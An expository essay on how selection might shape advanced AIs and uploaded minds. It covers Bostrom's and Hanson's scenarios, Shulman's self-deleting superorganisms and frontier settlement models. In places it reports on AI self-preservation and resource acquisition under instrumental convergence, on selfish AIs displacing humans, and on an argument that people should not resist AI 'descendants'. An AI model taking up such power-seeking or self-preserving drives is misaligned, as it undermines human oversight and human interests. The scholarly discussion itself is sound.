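# Selection pressures among advanced agents after a technological singularity

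## What selection among advanced agents would mean

Writers on the long-term future have discussed selection among advanced agents since the 1990s. If many artificial intelligences, emulated human minds or whole civilisations of them compete, some will gain resources and copies faster than others, and the traits that help them do so may become common. Writers disagree about which traits those would be. One worry is that the winners would be the agents most willing to use force, or the ones that no argument or threat can sway. Another is that they would be agents that had given up everything enjoyable in life to grow faster. Nobody has yet found a sign of another civilisation, which may be evidence about what kind survives.

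Most of this literature places the competition after a technological singularity, a period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and technology then advances too fast for earlier trends to be a guide. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity more strictly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and he thinks the laws of physics probably rule that out. The strict version comes from an argument about computing speed. Suppose speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Once AIs of human ability take over, each doubling still takes two years of their subjective time, but they think twice as fast after each one. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Real machines would hit physical limits well before that,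 but the selection arguments need only a few doublings.

An advanced agent is a goal-directed system at or above human ability. It may be an AI, an organised group of AIs, or an upload, which is a human mind that runs as software. Nobody can make an upload today, but *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how it might be done. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would then use the scans to map the neurons and their connections, and a large enough computer would run a model of that network.

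Either kind of software could multiply far faster than any human population. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs some fifteen years to mature. A copy of an upload begins as an adult with all the skills of the original, and Hutter expects copying one to be as cheap as copying any other data, apart from the memory and computing power to run it. Finding that hardware is probably the slow part. Bostrom puts the potential doubling time of an upload population at "days or less". The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, goes further and imagines several generations of AIs within minutes, though he counts edits to an agent's code as new generations. Large numbers of agents running at once are already a fact. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite OpenAI's account of roughly 10,000 agents that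 worked on a single mathematical problem in 2026. (Those agents shared their findings and were not competing for the right to make copies, so the case shows scale and nothing more.)

Unchecked copying increases the number of agents exponentially, so it soon uses up whatever resources there are. Bostrom points out that even agents spreading through space in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially with time. Scarcity therefore returns, however rich the society was at the start, and leads to competition again.

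### Three conditions and the odds rule

Selection is change in a population because some inherited traits lead to more copies or more resources than others. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, which Hendrycks applies to AI: members of the population must vary, later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance in a broad sense), and the variants must spread at different rates. Because none of these conditions requires genes, Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015) think in *Digital Genesis* that Darwin's logic holds for any system of entities that meets them.

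In a population of uploads that earn money and buy computer time, some might be thrifty and spend all their earnings on new copies, while others keep back a tenth for music and conversation. If copies inherit the habits of their originals, the thrifty type becomes a larger share of the population. If thrift is only a passing mood, this week's thrifty uploads leave more copies, but next week those copies are no thriftier than anyone else. If every upload is equally thrifty, selection has no difference to act on. And if a government hands out hardware in equal shares and forbids private purchase, thrift has no effect on growth and the mix stays roughly the same.

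The resemblance between generations can be loose. Hendrycks counts it as inheritance when one agent imitates another, or when developers train a new system from scratch using the old one's data and designs. Human groups already pass on fertility this way. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes all birth control and sees large families as a blessing. Research he cites from 1953 put their average at nine children per woman.

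Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent increases its copies or resources in a given environment. It does not measure worth. The environment includes laws and customs as well as physics, so the same agent may be fit under one tax code and unfit under another.

The arithmetic is short. Let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the numbers of two types, and let each type multiply by a factor $w_A$ or $w_B$ per generation. Then

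$$\frac{N_A(t)}{N_B(t)} = \left(\frac{w_A}{w_B}\right)^{t} \frac{N_A(0)}{N_B(0)}.$$

Each generation multiplies the ratio of type A to type B by A's fitness relative to B's. Lo and Zhao use an equivalent formula for population shares, since the total population cancels when you divide one type's share by the other's.

Now give type A an advantage of 1%, so that the ratio is 1.01, and start it at one in a million. It reaches parity when $1.01^t$ equals about a million:

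$$t \approx \frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}390 \text{ generations}.$$

Type A takes about 1,389 generations to reach half the population. That is nearly 35,000 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, but under four years for software that makes one copy a day. An observer would see very little change for most of that time, because type A needs about 927 generations to reach even 1% of the population. It then takes another 462 to reach half, and 462 more to reach 99%. The size of the advantage matters far more than the starting share. With a 10% advantage, type A reaches half the population in 145 generations, whereas starting at one in a billion lengthens the original wait by only half.

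The rule doesn't require the population to grow. This matters because a population that doubled every day for 1,390 days, as in the example, would need more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe. If a shortage of hardware cuts both types by the same proportion, the cut doesn't affect their ratio, and the odds move as before. Because the rule tracks shares and not absolute numbers, a type can also shrink to a millionth of the population without losing any members, if everyone else has multiplied.

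Constant relative fitness is the assumption most likely to fail. When conditions fluctuate, a type's long-run success depends on the product of its growth ratios relative to its rivals over time, not on their simple average. A type that gains 50% on its rival in good years and loses 50% in bad ones breaks even on the simple average, but its numbers relative to the rival fall by a quarter over each pair of good and bad years ($1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$). Lo and Zhao's model includes this effect, and in it a lineage that stakes everything on the likelier outcome dies out the first time the other one happens. They also prove that the expected time for a rare type to become common grows with the logarithm of its initial rarity, divided by its advantage in average logarithmic growth. If a type is absent at the start and no new variants arise, selection cannot make it common.

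### Deliberate choice and instrumental convergence

Agents that can foresee competition may change their conduct before anyone displaces them. Bostrom considers powers that spend part of their wealth on worthwhile activity for its own sake and expect to lose ground to more single-minded rivals. Such powers might cut that spending at once. An outside observer would then see the behaviour years before selection would have produced it, even though no type had lost any share to another.

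Selection and learning can change a population's behaviour at very different speeds. Lo and Zhao compare a population whose members have fixed behaviour, so that only selection can change the mix, with one whose members learn and pass on what they learn. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the fastest-growing behaviour, the learning population closes 99% of the gap in 44 generations, even if no member started with that behaviour. As slower-growing members catch up, differences in growth shrink and selection weakens. The comparison favours learning because, in this version of the model, everything members learn moves them towards the fastest-growing behaviour.

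An agent that gives up its pleasures for strategic reasons keeps its old goals and can return to them if the rival collapses or agrees to a truce. Once selection has replaced such agents with others that never cared for pleasure, a truce won't restore the old goals. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) allows for both routes, since the search for winning strategies may proceed through intentional planning or through variation followed by selection. The two can happen together, and ruthless conduct alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

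Instrumental convergence is even easier to mistake for selection, because it would also lead to a world full of agents that seek power. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims serve almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals will probably share them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers. Even an AI that cares only about one small region of space has reason to gather resources from distant stars, since it could use them to defend that region or to work out how to make better use of it.

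Instrumental convergence does not require a population, a rival or a second generation. Bostrom's clearest cases concern a single superintelligence with no competitors, and he concedes that having equals complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. Convergence is a claim about how agents behave given whatever goals they have, while selection changes which goals are common.

The two ideas are even in tension. If the pi-calculator, the paperclip-maker and the philanthropist all pursue resources with equal skill, their final goals make no difference to their growth, the ratio in the odds rule is 1, and there is no selection among those goals. An argument from selection must therefore be based on some advantage that remains once every intelligent agent understands the value of power.

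### The argument in four premises

In Hutter's compact version of the general argument, a society of software agents cooperates and competes over limited computing resources. Agents with the goal of acquiring resources will acquire more of them and spread, while the others will perish. Before long, nearly all the remaining agents will aim to compete for resources and will restrain their hostility only when doing so benefits them. The argument is weakest at its first step, which assumes that agents with the goal of acquiring resources will get more of them than others do. Agents can also want resources merely as a means to other goals, so Hutter needs a further reason why those agents would fall behind.

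With that reason included, the argument has four premises and depends on all of them. If one fails, the conclusion might still come true for a reason other than selection. For example, the first powerful agents could be aggressive because someone designed them that way.

1. *Advanced agents will differ in inherited ways that affect their growth.* Copying errors are unlikely to be the main source of difference, since software can check a copy against the original before running it. Bostrom expects new types to arise anyway as agents learn, enhance themselves and recombine parts of their minds, and he thinks that some people alive now would happily make as many copies of themselves as they could. Whether the conditions for selection would really hold is in dispute even for near-term AI, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, show in answering a critic who finds their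 warnings overstated.

2. *The traits that win are aggressive, rigid or indifferent to welfare.* An aggressive strategy takes or destroys what others hold or could claim, by force or threat. Fast expansion into empty space is a different thing. A rigid strategy does not change in response to argument, threat or new circumstances. Indifference to welfare is Bostrom's main concern, since he fears that efficient agents could displace those that enjoy life. The odds rule is neutral between all of these and their opposites, so each needs its own case. When Hendrycks argues that selection favours "selfish" AIs, the word covers any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI that does a job more cheaply than a person, and leaves that person unemployed, can qualify. That is a long way from violence.

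3. *Agents with other goals cannot simply copy the winning behaviour.* The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the name strategy-stealing to the opposite possibility. In Carlsmith's illustration, a utilitarian and a paperclip-maximiser gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they finally build. The premise holds if some winning behaviour is one that the imitator cannot adopt without ruining what it cares about. An agent that wants to do something with a galaxy, for example, will hesitate to burn it for a little extra speed.

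4. *Nothing stops the competition before it has done its work.* A 1% advantage has to last for well over a thousand generations to carry a type from one in a million to half the population, and a levy that took about 1% off that type's growth each generation would cancel it. Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep such a levy in place, because any smaller power that held back its own fastest growers would lose ground to its neighbours. Competition might also end early for a duller reason. If holding resources turned out to be much cheaper than seizing them, the first owners could keep what they had, and a faster-growing type would run out of anything left to claim.

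## The argument that efficient agents displace those that enjoy life

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom challenges what he calls the Panglossian view, the assumption that because evolution has produced minds, language and science, it will go on producing things worth having. He wants readers to be agnostic and doesn't claim that the opposite will happen. He describes two futures in which evolution keeps building more complex and more intelligent systems while everything people care about disappears.

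Past progress is weak evidence partly because nobody could have observed its failure. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before anything evolves that can wonder about its origins. Every observer would still live on one of the remaining planets and see a history of progress. Observers would see the same thing if life nearly always produced intelligence, so the fact that it did so on Earth doesn't, alone, favour either hypothesis. Bostrom allows that the details of evolutionary history might still provide some evidence. But even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, progress could still stop there, and the rest of his argument concerns that possibility.

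### Human tastes and the return of scarcity

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they allowed, but very few men want that. People want sex, love and a family of manageable size, and those wants produced plenty of children in the environment where humans evolved. Bostrom calls the present situation an evolutionary disequilibrium because human tastes no longer maximise fitness. A twin study he cites found 35% lower reproductive fitness among university-educated women than among women with less than seven years of schooling. If technology and society stayed as they are today, he would expect people to evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control, unless cultural change removed the mismatch first.

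Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for the past two centuries partly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Uploads could copy themselves without that delay, and those who like making copies would not want to limit their number. Bostrom thinks a state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy freely would soon go bankrupt, even with very fast economic growth.

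Space settlement would put off the problem only briefly. If settlers move outwards in all directions at a constant speed $v$, the volume they have reached after $t$ years is

$$V(t) = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi (vt)^3,$$

which grows by a fraction of about $3/t$ per year: 3% in year 100 but only 0.3% in year 1,000. A population that grows by 1% every year therefore lags behind its territory for about 300 years and outpaces it ever after. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 the territory becomes eight times as large, while the population would have to become about 21,000 times as large to keep up its growth. For a population that doubles every year, the easy period lasts a little over four years.

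### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, neuroscientists learn to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so standards spread. An upload first rents a specialist module for arithmetic, later hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hires an executive module to read its goals and run its life. Uploads that keep these functions for themselves pay more for the same result, so the others displace them. The final economy might consist of single modules and vast colonies of modules, with no human kind of mind.

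The argument might fail if the most efficient working unit were about the size of one human mind. This could happen if, for instance, a mathematics module worked well only with a language module that fits it. Bostrom sees no reason to be confident of this, since human minds may be organized as they are because of limits of neurons that software would not have.

It is also unclear whether a colony of modules would feel anything. Bostrom compares such colonies with companies and states, which most people don't regard as conscious in their own right. The comparison isn't very strong, because employees exchange little information, whereas his modules could send each other high-bandwidth signals, much as the parts of one brain do. Still, he claims only that a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody there to benefit is possible. He fears a world of machines without experience, so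 conscious minds on silicon would not trouble him in the same way.

The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a similar end for companies in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). A firm that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks that lend only to grow replace its shareholders. Its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. Each change raises profits. Eventually all firms are like this, and none makes anything for a person. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and credits the idea to his reading of the writer Nick Land. The scenario doesn't depend on uploads or on brain modules that fit together, so it could happen even if Bostrom is wrong about outsourcing.

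In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", Bostrom's other scenario, the agents stay conscious. People joke, dance, fall in love and do philosophy because these tendencies were adaptive for their ancestors. A future economy might instead reward "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. This requires only that leisure use more resources than it returns. The result is less bleak than a world of mindless modules, since a drudge's life may have some value.

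### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents *eudaemonic* if they spend some of their resources on conscious, worthwhile activity for its own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, which spend everything on growth and copying. Eudaemonic agents could be "outcompeted" in two senses. The fitness-maximisers might gradually acquire their resources until the eudaemonic agents have none left and die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without any fall in their numbers, while their share of the population and of total wealth falls towards zero.

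He doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold on to their property forever, since much more powerful neighbours might seize it in a coup or quietly change the laws. He also counts their shrinking share as a disaster even if nobody steals from them, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter, space and sunlight that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. Even firm property rights would not protect resources that nobody owns yet, such as the stars.

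A falling share is a poor measure of what eudaemonic agents lose, which depends on what they would otherwise have had. If their share drops from 100% to 1% while total wealth grows a thousandfold, they end up with ten times what they had. Bostrom accepts this. He says that property-owning robots without feelings could do good on balance if they made the total larger, and that the aim should be to maximise the resources in eudaemonic hands. The shrinking share is therefore a disaster only if the fitness-maximisers take resources that eudaemonic agents would have reached without them. That seems plausible for distant galaxies, but much less so for wealth that only the fitness-maximisers knew how to produce.

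### Could art and play survive as signals?

Dancing and poetry look useless, but people did such things in the Pleistocene, so the recent mismatch between tastes and fitness can't explain them. One evolutionary explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals. A sickly peacock cannot grow and maintain a splendid tail, so a peahen that prefers splendid tails gets a healthy mate. Wit or lavish hospitality may similarly reveal intelligence or wealth. If advanced agents also have qualities that others can't observe directly, play and perhaps even consciousness might survive because they signal those qualities.

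Bostrom has three replies. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they reproduce by copying. But allies, creditors and enemies would still want to know whom they are dealing with. Second, advanced agents will probably have more efficient ways to prove their qualities to these audiences too. A bank considering a loan today looks more at the applicant's accounts than at the applicant's Rolex. An auditor who could inspect an upload's software might certify its abilities with much less effort than it takes to become a good poet. Third, a costly signal may have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth, and gang violence is also partly display.

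He concedes that he can't rule out this hope. Auditing should work best when inspectors know what to look for, such as who owns an asset. It may work less well for originality, since the easiest way for a mind to show that it can produce something new may be to do so. That leaves some room for art, though perhaps only for the kinds that demonstrate ability to an employer.

### Hanson's upload economy

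Ten years before Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), had worked out how copying would affect wages. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind either way whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if the copy would find its life worth living, and for her that means an income of at least $m$. If the copy has to borrow an amount $L$ for its hardware at an interest rate $r$, then in symbols (Hanson uses words) she agrees as long as the wage $w$ satisfies

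$$w - rL \ge m.$$

Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes $w$ down, and the copying continues until the two sides are equal. Suppose it costs 100 a year to run an upload, she insists on 120 for each copy, and the interest comes to 20. She stops copying herself when the wage falls to 140. An equally skilled lawyer who is content with 105 will go on copying himself until the wage is 125, which leaves each of her copies 15 short of what she insists on. Before long most contract lawyers are copies of him. Hanson's argument requires only a few such uploads, enough that they can't conspire to keep wages up. Wages will then fall even if everyone else refuses to make copies that will work for so little.

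If people's values stayed as they are, the population explosion would stop with wages well above subsistence, since few capable people today would work for so little. But Hanson expects selection to change those values. The uploads willing to work for the least would make the most copies, so the typical upload would soon resemble the few originals who "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, who would be the most likely to repay their loans.

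Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that copies itself wildly for the sake of company loses out in the long run to one that invests well. He does expect spending on "frills" that don't earn back their cost to disappear. If joy is such a frill, his argument explains how All-Work-And-No-Fun would come about.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives numerical forecasts for a society of uploads, which he calls "ems". Once about a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, and engineers have found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most of that income goes to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. They show off less than people do now,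 because they are poorer and know each other better. But they feel no hunger, sickness or physical pain, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds. Bayesian Investor's review, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), objects that most of them live too comfortably to be charity cases.

Critics thought Hanson had made his workers too human. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Alexander goes further and imagines workers on permanent simulated stimulants, whose bosses can switch their reward centres on and off. He sees almost no interesting difference between such an economy and one with nobody in it.

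In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that much apparent idleness is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Love and friendship help people build the relationships their careers depend on. These habits arose because they made human ancestors more competitive, so he expects employers to adapt them for new uses before discarding them.

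Hanson limits this reply to the early upload era and says he can offer no long-term assurances. He assumes that engineers understand brains too poorly to do more than adjust them, and in his 1994 essay the upload era ends once engineers can merge minds or split off parts. The outsourcing Bostrom describes starts at that point. So Hanson's reply gives reason to think a joyless economy is less likely while minds remain hard to edit, but it doesn't apply to the Mindless Outsourcers.

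Parts of this economic argument apply even if uploads never arrive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case about software that can replace human workers at every task. But uploads start with human tastes, which selection gradually weakens, while an AI built from scratch might never have had those tastes.

### Shulman's superorganisms

When wages are near subsistence, a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that the largest gains would go to uploads that don't mind deletion. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

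Human workers get tired and bored, and they sleep. A superorganism could save an upload when it is working best. For each short job, it would start a fresh copy from that save, then delete the copy and give the hardware to the next one. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

Deletion also makes it easier to experiment on minds. A group could train thousands of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. These improvements accumulate, whereas the gain from working at peak state comes only once. If each copy is deleted before experience can change its goals, the group's members can trust each other without courts or contracts. They can also agree to limit their numbers, so that unrestrained copying doesn't compete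 away the profits from an improvement.

Some humans would make suitable founders. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that being replaced in this way differs from being deleted while a twin copy carries on. But some people would accept deletion for other reasons, as a soldier accepts death for her country. Selection requires only a few founders of this kind, just as a few lawyers willing to work for low pay are enough to drive down wages in Hanson's argument.

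Indifference to individual death could matter in war too. Suppose that a first strike would completely destroy the enemy, but that retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, which ought to deter them. Members of a superorganism would regard the deletions as routine and rebuild their numbers on captured hardware. (They would still have to want the war. Shulman's example shows only that one reason to avoid it has gone.)

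It is unclear whether superorganisms would make the outcome Bostrom fears more or less likely. Their stable goals could preserve a founder's love of music as easily as a founder's love of work, and Shulman thinks they would find it easier to create a singleton that ends the competition. Until then, each group would be under pressure to try altering its members' minds whenever this raised output, even at some risk to its values.

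Copying can also greatly reduce the hardware that leisure requires. Alexander illustrates this with an upload that takes a holiday every day, while a thousand copies made each morning go to work and face deletion at the end of their shift. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays, but only about one upload in a thousand is actually enjoying one at any given moment. If happy memories make better workers, selection might well keep the holidays, since they take up only about a thousandth of the hardware. Whether this answers Bostrom depends on how much a remembered pleasure is worth.

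### Is the evolved outcome bad?

Bostrom rejects the view that fitter agents deserve the resources, giving the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its success would not be a good thing.

Hanson defends the upload economy mainly by appealing to the value of the lives in it. In a published exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), he argues that it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, just as he is glad that others created him. Any policy that greatly raised upload wages would do so by preventing most uploads from existing, which he counts against it. Many philosophers resist this reasoning because it leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happier one. Hanson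 says he has never found this conclusion repugnant.

Hughes answers that people who don't exist yet have no rights, so limiting copies doesn't wrong them. He calls the selection of uncomplaining workers a form of Social Darwinism. He would cap everyone's work at 50 hours a week and reserve 30% of each upload's processing time for its own enrichment.

Caplan asked Hanson to score some futures from 0 to 10 and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gives a 2 to a future in which humans never build any AI and eventually die out naturally. He gives a 5 to reaching the upload stage, and lowers that only to 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year later, an answer Caplan wrote that he had feared.

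This kind of defence applies to drudges only if they are glad to be alive, and it does not apply to the Mindless Outsourcers. A world without experience contains no lives worth living, however many modules it has, so Hanson's reasoning should lead him to agree with Bostrom about that scenario.

Hanson also argues for deferring to descendants because they are descendants. People today live in ways that would have appalled their ancestors, and they call the change moral progress. Hanson thinks much of it is adaptation to new circumstances and that such adaptation will continue. He asks readers to consider the upload world from its inhabitants' point of view before disowning them. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he extends this argument to AIs, which he calls "literally our descendants", and describes the urge to fight them for their strangeness as a huge evolutionary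 mistake. He defends the wording in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* on the grounds that descent doesn't require DNA in the general theory of Darwinian selection.

Even if he is right about the word, an evolutionary mistake is a mistake by the standard of fitness, and Bostrom used the plague example to argue that this standard doesn't settle what is good. The comparison with children also has limits. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor observes that human generations don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Alexander concedes that his values are provincial and arbitrary, but says he would defend them anyway. He suspects that most people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own.

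Hanson's deference has some force against anyone who objects to the future only because it is strange, but less against Bostrom, who says he would accept very alien minds if they were conscious and their lives went well.

In a more recent post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson questions whether present values merit so much protection. He thinks they are already drifting fast, in directions that make societies less able to sustain themselves, and so are "not so precious". In his view, anything people want to keep, such as open inquiry, will last only as part of a culture that competes well. That may be sound advice for open inquiry, which probably helps a culture compete, but Bostrom is worried about the things that don't. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz records an exchange in which a discussant named Katja suggests that a core of human values, including happiness, has changed little beneath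 the surface. Hanson replies that the ancients didn't care much about happiness.

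## Hanson's model of selection at the frontier of space settlement

Hanson's working paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models the frontier, the outer edge of a spreading wave of space settlement. He argues that if nobody can reserve territory in advance, everyone at the frontier will eventually descend from the settlers who moved on fastest, and they will put all their resources into moving on again. Although these settlers would have unclaimed matter and starlight ahead of them, he concludes that they would live no more comfortably than the workers in his upload economy, who are poor because they all bid for the same hardware.

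Hanson wrote the paper partly because he was dissatisfied with how astronomers searching for alien civilisations, such as Carl Sagan, relied on their own intuitions about how advanced societies behave. He wanted to use formal economic theory instead. A remark by Carl Feynman suggested a way to do this without guessing at alien tastes, since selection might determine behaviour at the frontier whatever the first settlers wanted.

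### Seeds, oases and unclaimed territory

In Hanson's model, space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed is a craft that lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which then launches its own seeds towards more distant oases.

Selection requires lasting differences, so Hanson assumes that the colonists' values either vary from the start or change often enough to supply variety. Each colony must be independent enough to act on its own values. The wave must also travel for a long time before it meets another civilisation's, because a fast lineage needs many generations to leave the slower ones behind.

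The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, and Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could when seeds fly at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Each seed must commit to a single target without knowing for certain who else is heading there, and if it finds the oasis occupied, it is too weak to try another.

Hanson also holds technology fixed, which he finds plausible for a time when engineers know the laws of physics well and have explored a very wide range of designs. The basic model treats all oases as alike and spreads them evenly through space. Seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, so he can ignore the exact position of each oasis and treat the wave as smooth.

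### The growth equation

A colony's success depends on how many of its seeds survive to reach the next landing site. Hanson writes that number as

$$G = \frac{R(T - x/v)}{C(v,h)\,A(bx)}.$$

- $G$ is the expected number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next site.
- $x$ is the distance a seed flies and $v$ is its speed, so $x/v$ is the flight time.
- $T$ is the time from one landing to the next. $T - x/v$ is therefore the time the colony spends at its oasis before launching. (It includes the time a seed needs to stop.)
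- $R$ is the resources the colony has by then, after it has paid for a launch site.
- $C$ is the cost of one more seed, which depends on its speed and on its hardness $h$, meaning how well it withstands the hazards of the flight.
- $A$ is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive. It rises with the distance $x$ and with $b$, which measures how dangerous each light-year is for a seed of that speed and hardness.

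$R/C$ is the number of seeds the colony can afford, and dividing by $A$ gives the number that arrive.

Suppose that seeds fly 100 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years, and that only one in a million survives. A colony that grows for 800 years before launching can afford 20 million seeds, so it has 20 successors on average. The whole cycle takes 1,000 years and moves the lineage forward by 100 light-years, an average of a tenth of the speed of light. (These figures are only an illustration, since Hanson leaves the functions general.)

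### Why slack disappears at the frontier

A lineage that produces twenty successors per colony multiplies easily, but it cannot stay at the frontier. Suppose a splinter group leaves after 700 years instead of 800, when it can launch only 5 million seeds. Five survive, so the group still multiplies, and its cycle is now 900 years. After 90,000 years it has travelled 10,000 light-years, while the lineage it left has travelled 9,000. Its descendants are numerous enough to fill the oases they reach, so those oases are taken by the time the slower lineage arrives.

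The same thing can then happen to the splinter group. As long as colonies have more than one successor on average, somebody can give up a few of them for extra speed and still multiply. Hanson therefore describes a stable frontier by the condition

$$\max_{x,\,T,\,v,\,h}\ \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1.$$

Here $x/T$ is the average speed of advance, including the stops. Colonists choose how far to fly, how long to wait, and how fast and how hard their seeds should be, to get the highest average speed that their lineage can sustain without dying out. At that speed $G$ equals 1, meaning that on average one of the seeds a colony launches survives.

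In the example, this might happen when colonies leave after 600 years with a million seeds each and advance at an eighth of the speed of light. If they left another 30 years earlier, they would have the resources for only about half as many seeds, and the number of colonies would halve each generation.

If each colony sends out a million seeds, each with a one-in-a-million chance of founding a successor, colonies average one successor each, but by chance about 37% have none and about 26% have two or more. On a curved front, the average must be above one because there is more space to fill further out. With hops of 100 light-years, each colony would need an average of about 1.21 successors at 1,000 light-years from the origin and 1.004 at 50,000 light-years.

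The frontier condition also determines when a colony should launch its seeds. Under what Hanson calls constant mortality, each light-year destroys the same fraction of the seeds still flying. In that case, a colony should launch when its current growth rate has fallen to its average growth rate since it was founded, because until then it gains more by waiting than it loses. For a colony that began as one seed and can build $N$ seeds after $s$ years, that average is $(\ln N)/s$, which is 2.3% a year for a million seeds after 600 years.

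It follows that frontier colonists don't leave while growth is still speeding up. Hanson tentatively concludes that if the first human colonists already behave in the way selection favors, they won't leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slows down, which would reverse its historical trend.

### How much a harder seed is worth

With constant mortality, the number of seeds needed for one survivor grows exponentially with distance, so $A = e^{bx}$, where $b$ is the death rate per light-year and $x$ is the distance. A seed hard enough to halve the death rate reduces $A$ to its square root. If one plain seed in a million survives, then one hard seed in a thousand survives the same trip. A colony would therefore need a thousand times fewer hard seeds to get one successor, and it would be willing to use up to a thousand times the resources on each.

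Hanson's own example starts higher, with a trillion plain seeds, which are equivalent to a million seeds that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are twice as hard again. The same arithmetic applies to any innovation that halves the death rate.

A colony could also use the harder seeds to cover 200 light-years per hop instead of 100, with the same losses. If these seeds took no more resources to build than plain ones, a full cycle would take 1,000 years instead of 800, but the lineage would advance at a fifth of the speed of light instead of an eighth and would soon be ahead of any lineage without them.

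The premium is this large only if flights are very deadly. If half of all seeds already survived, halving the death rate would raise survival to about 71%, and a colony would spend only 1.4 times as much on each seed. Hanson doesn't estimate how deadly interstellar flight would be, so we can't tell from the model how large the premium is in practice.

### Behind the frontier

Most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so Hanson is especially interested in the colonists there. At first they are simply unlucky. A late launch or a slow flight drops a lineage back into a region where others have already taken many of the oases. He assumes that these colonists keep the values that selection gave their ancestors, and care only about where and when their descendants land. Let $r$ be the distance from the origin of the wave and $t$ the time. The value $U$ of a successful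 landing is then

$$U(r,t) = \max_{x,\,T,\,v,\,h}\ G \cdot Q(r+x,\,t+T) \cdot U(r+x,\,t+T),$$

where $Q$ is the chance that a seed finds its target free. The value of a colony is the number of seeds it delivers, times the chance that each can settle, times the value of settling there. Nothing in the equation represents what colonists might enjoy at the oasis they already have.

A colony launches when its growth rate falls to the rate at which it loses value by waiting. Waiting loses more value at the frontier, where rivals are about to take the oases ahead, than further back, where rivals have already taken many of them. Behind the frontier, each generation therefore stays longer than its parents did. Colonists there also settle for poorer kinds of oasis and put more resources into finding out which ones are free. In a wave that has reached a steady shape, successive generations become more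 numerous but fall further behind the frontier.

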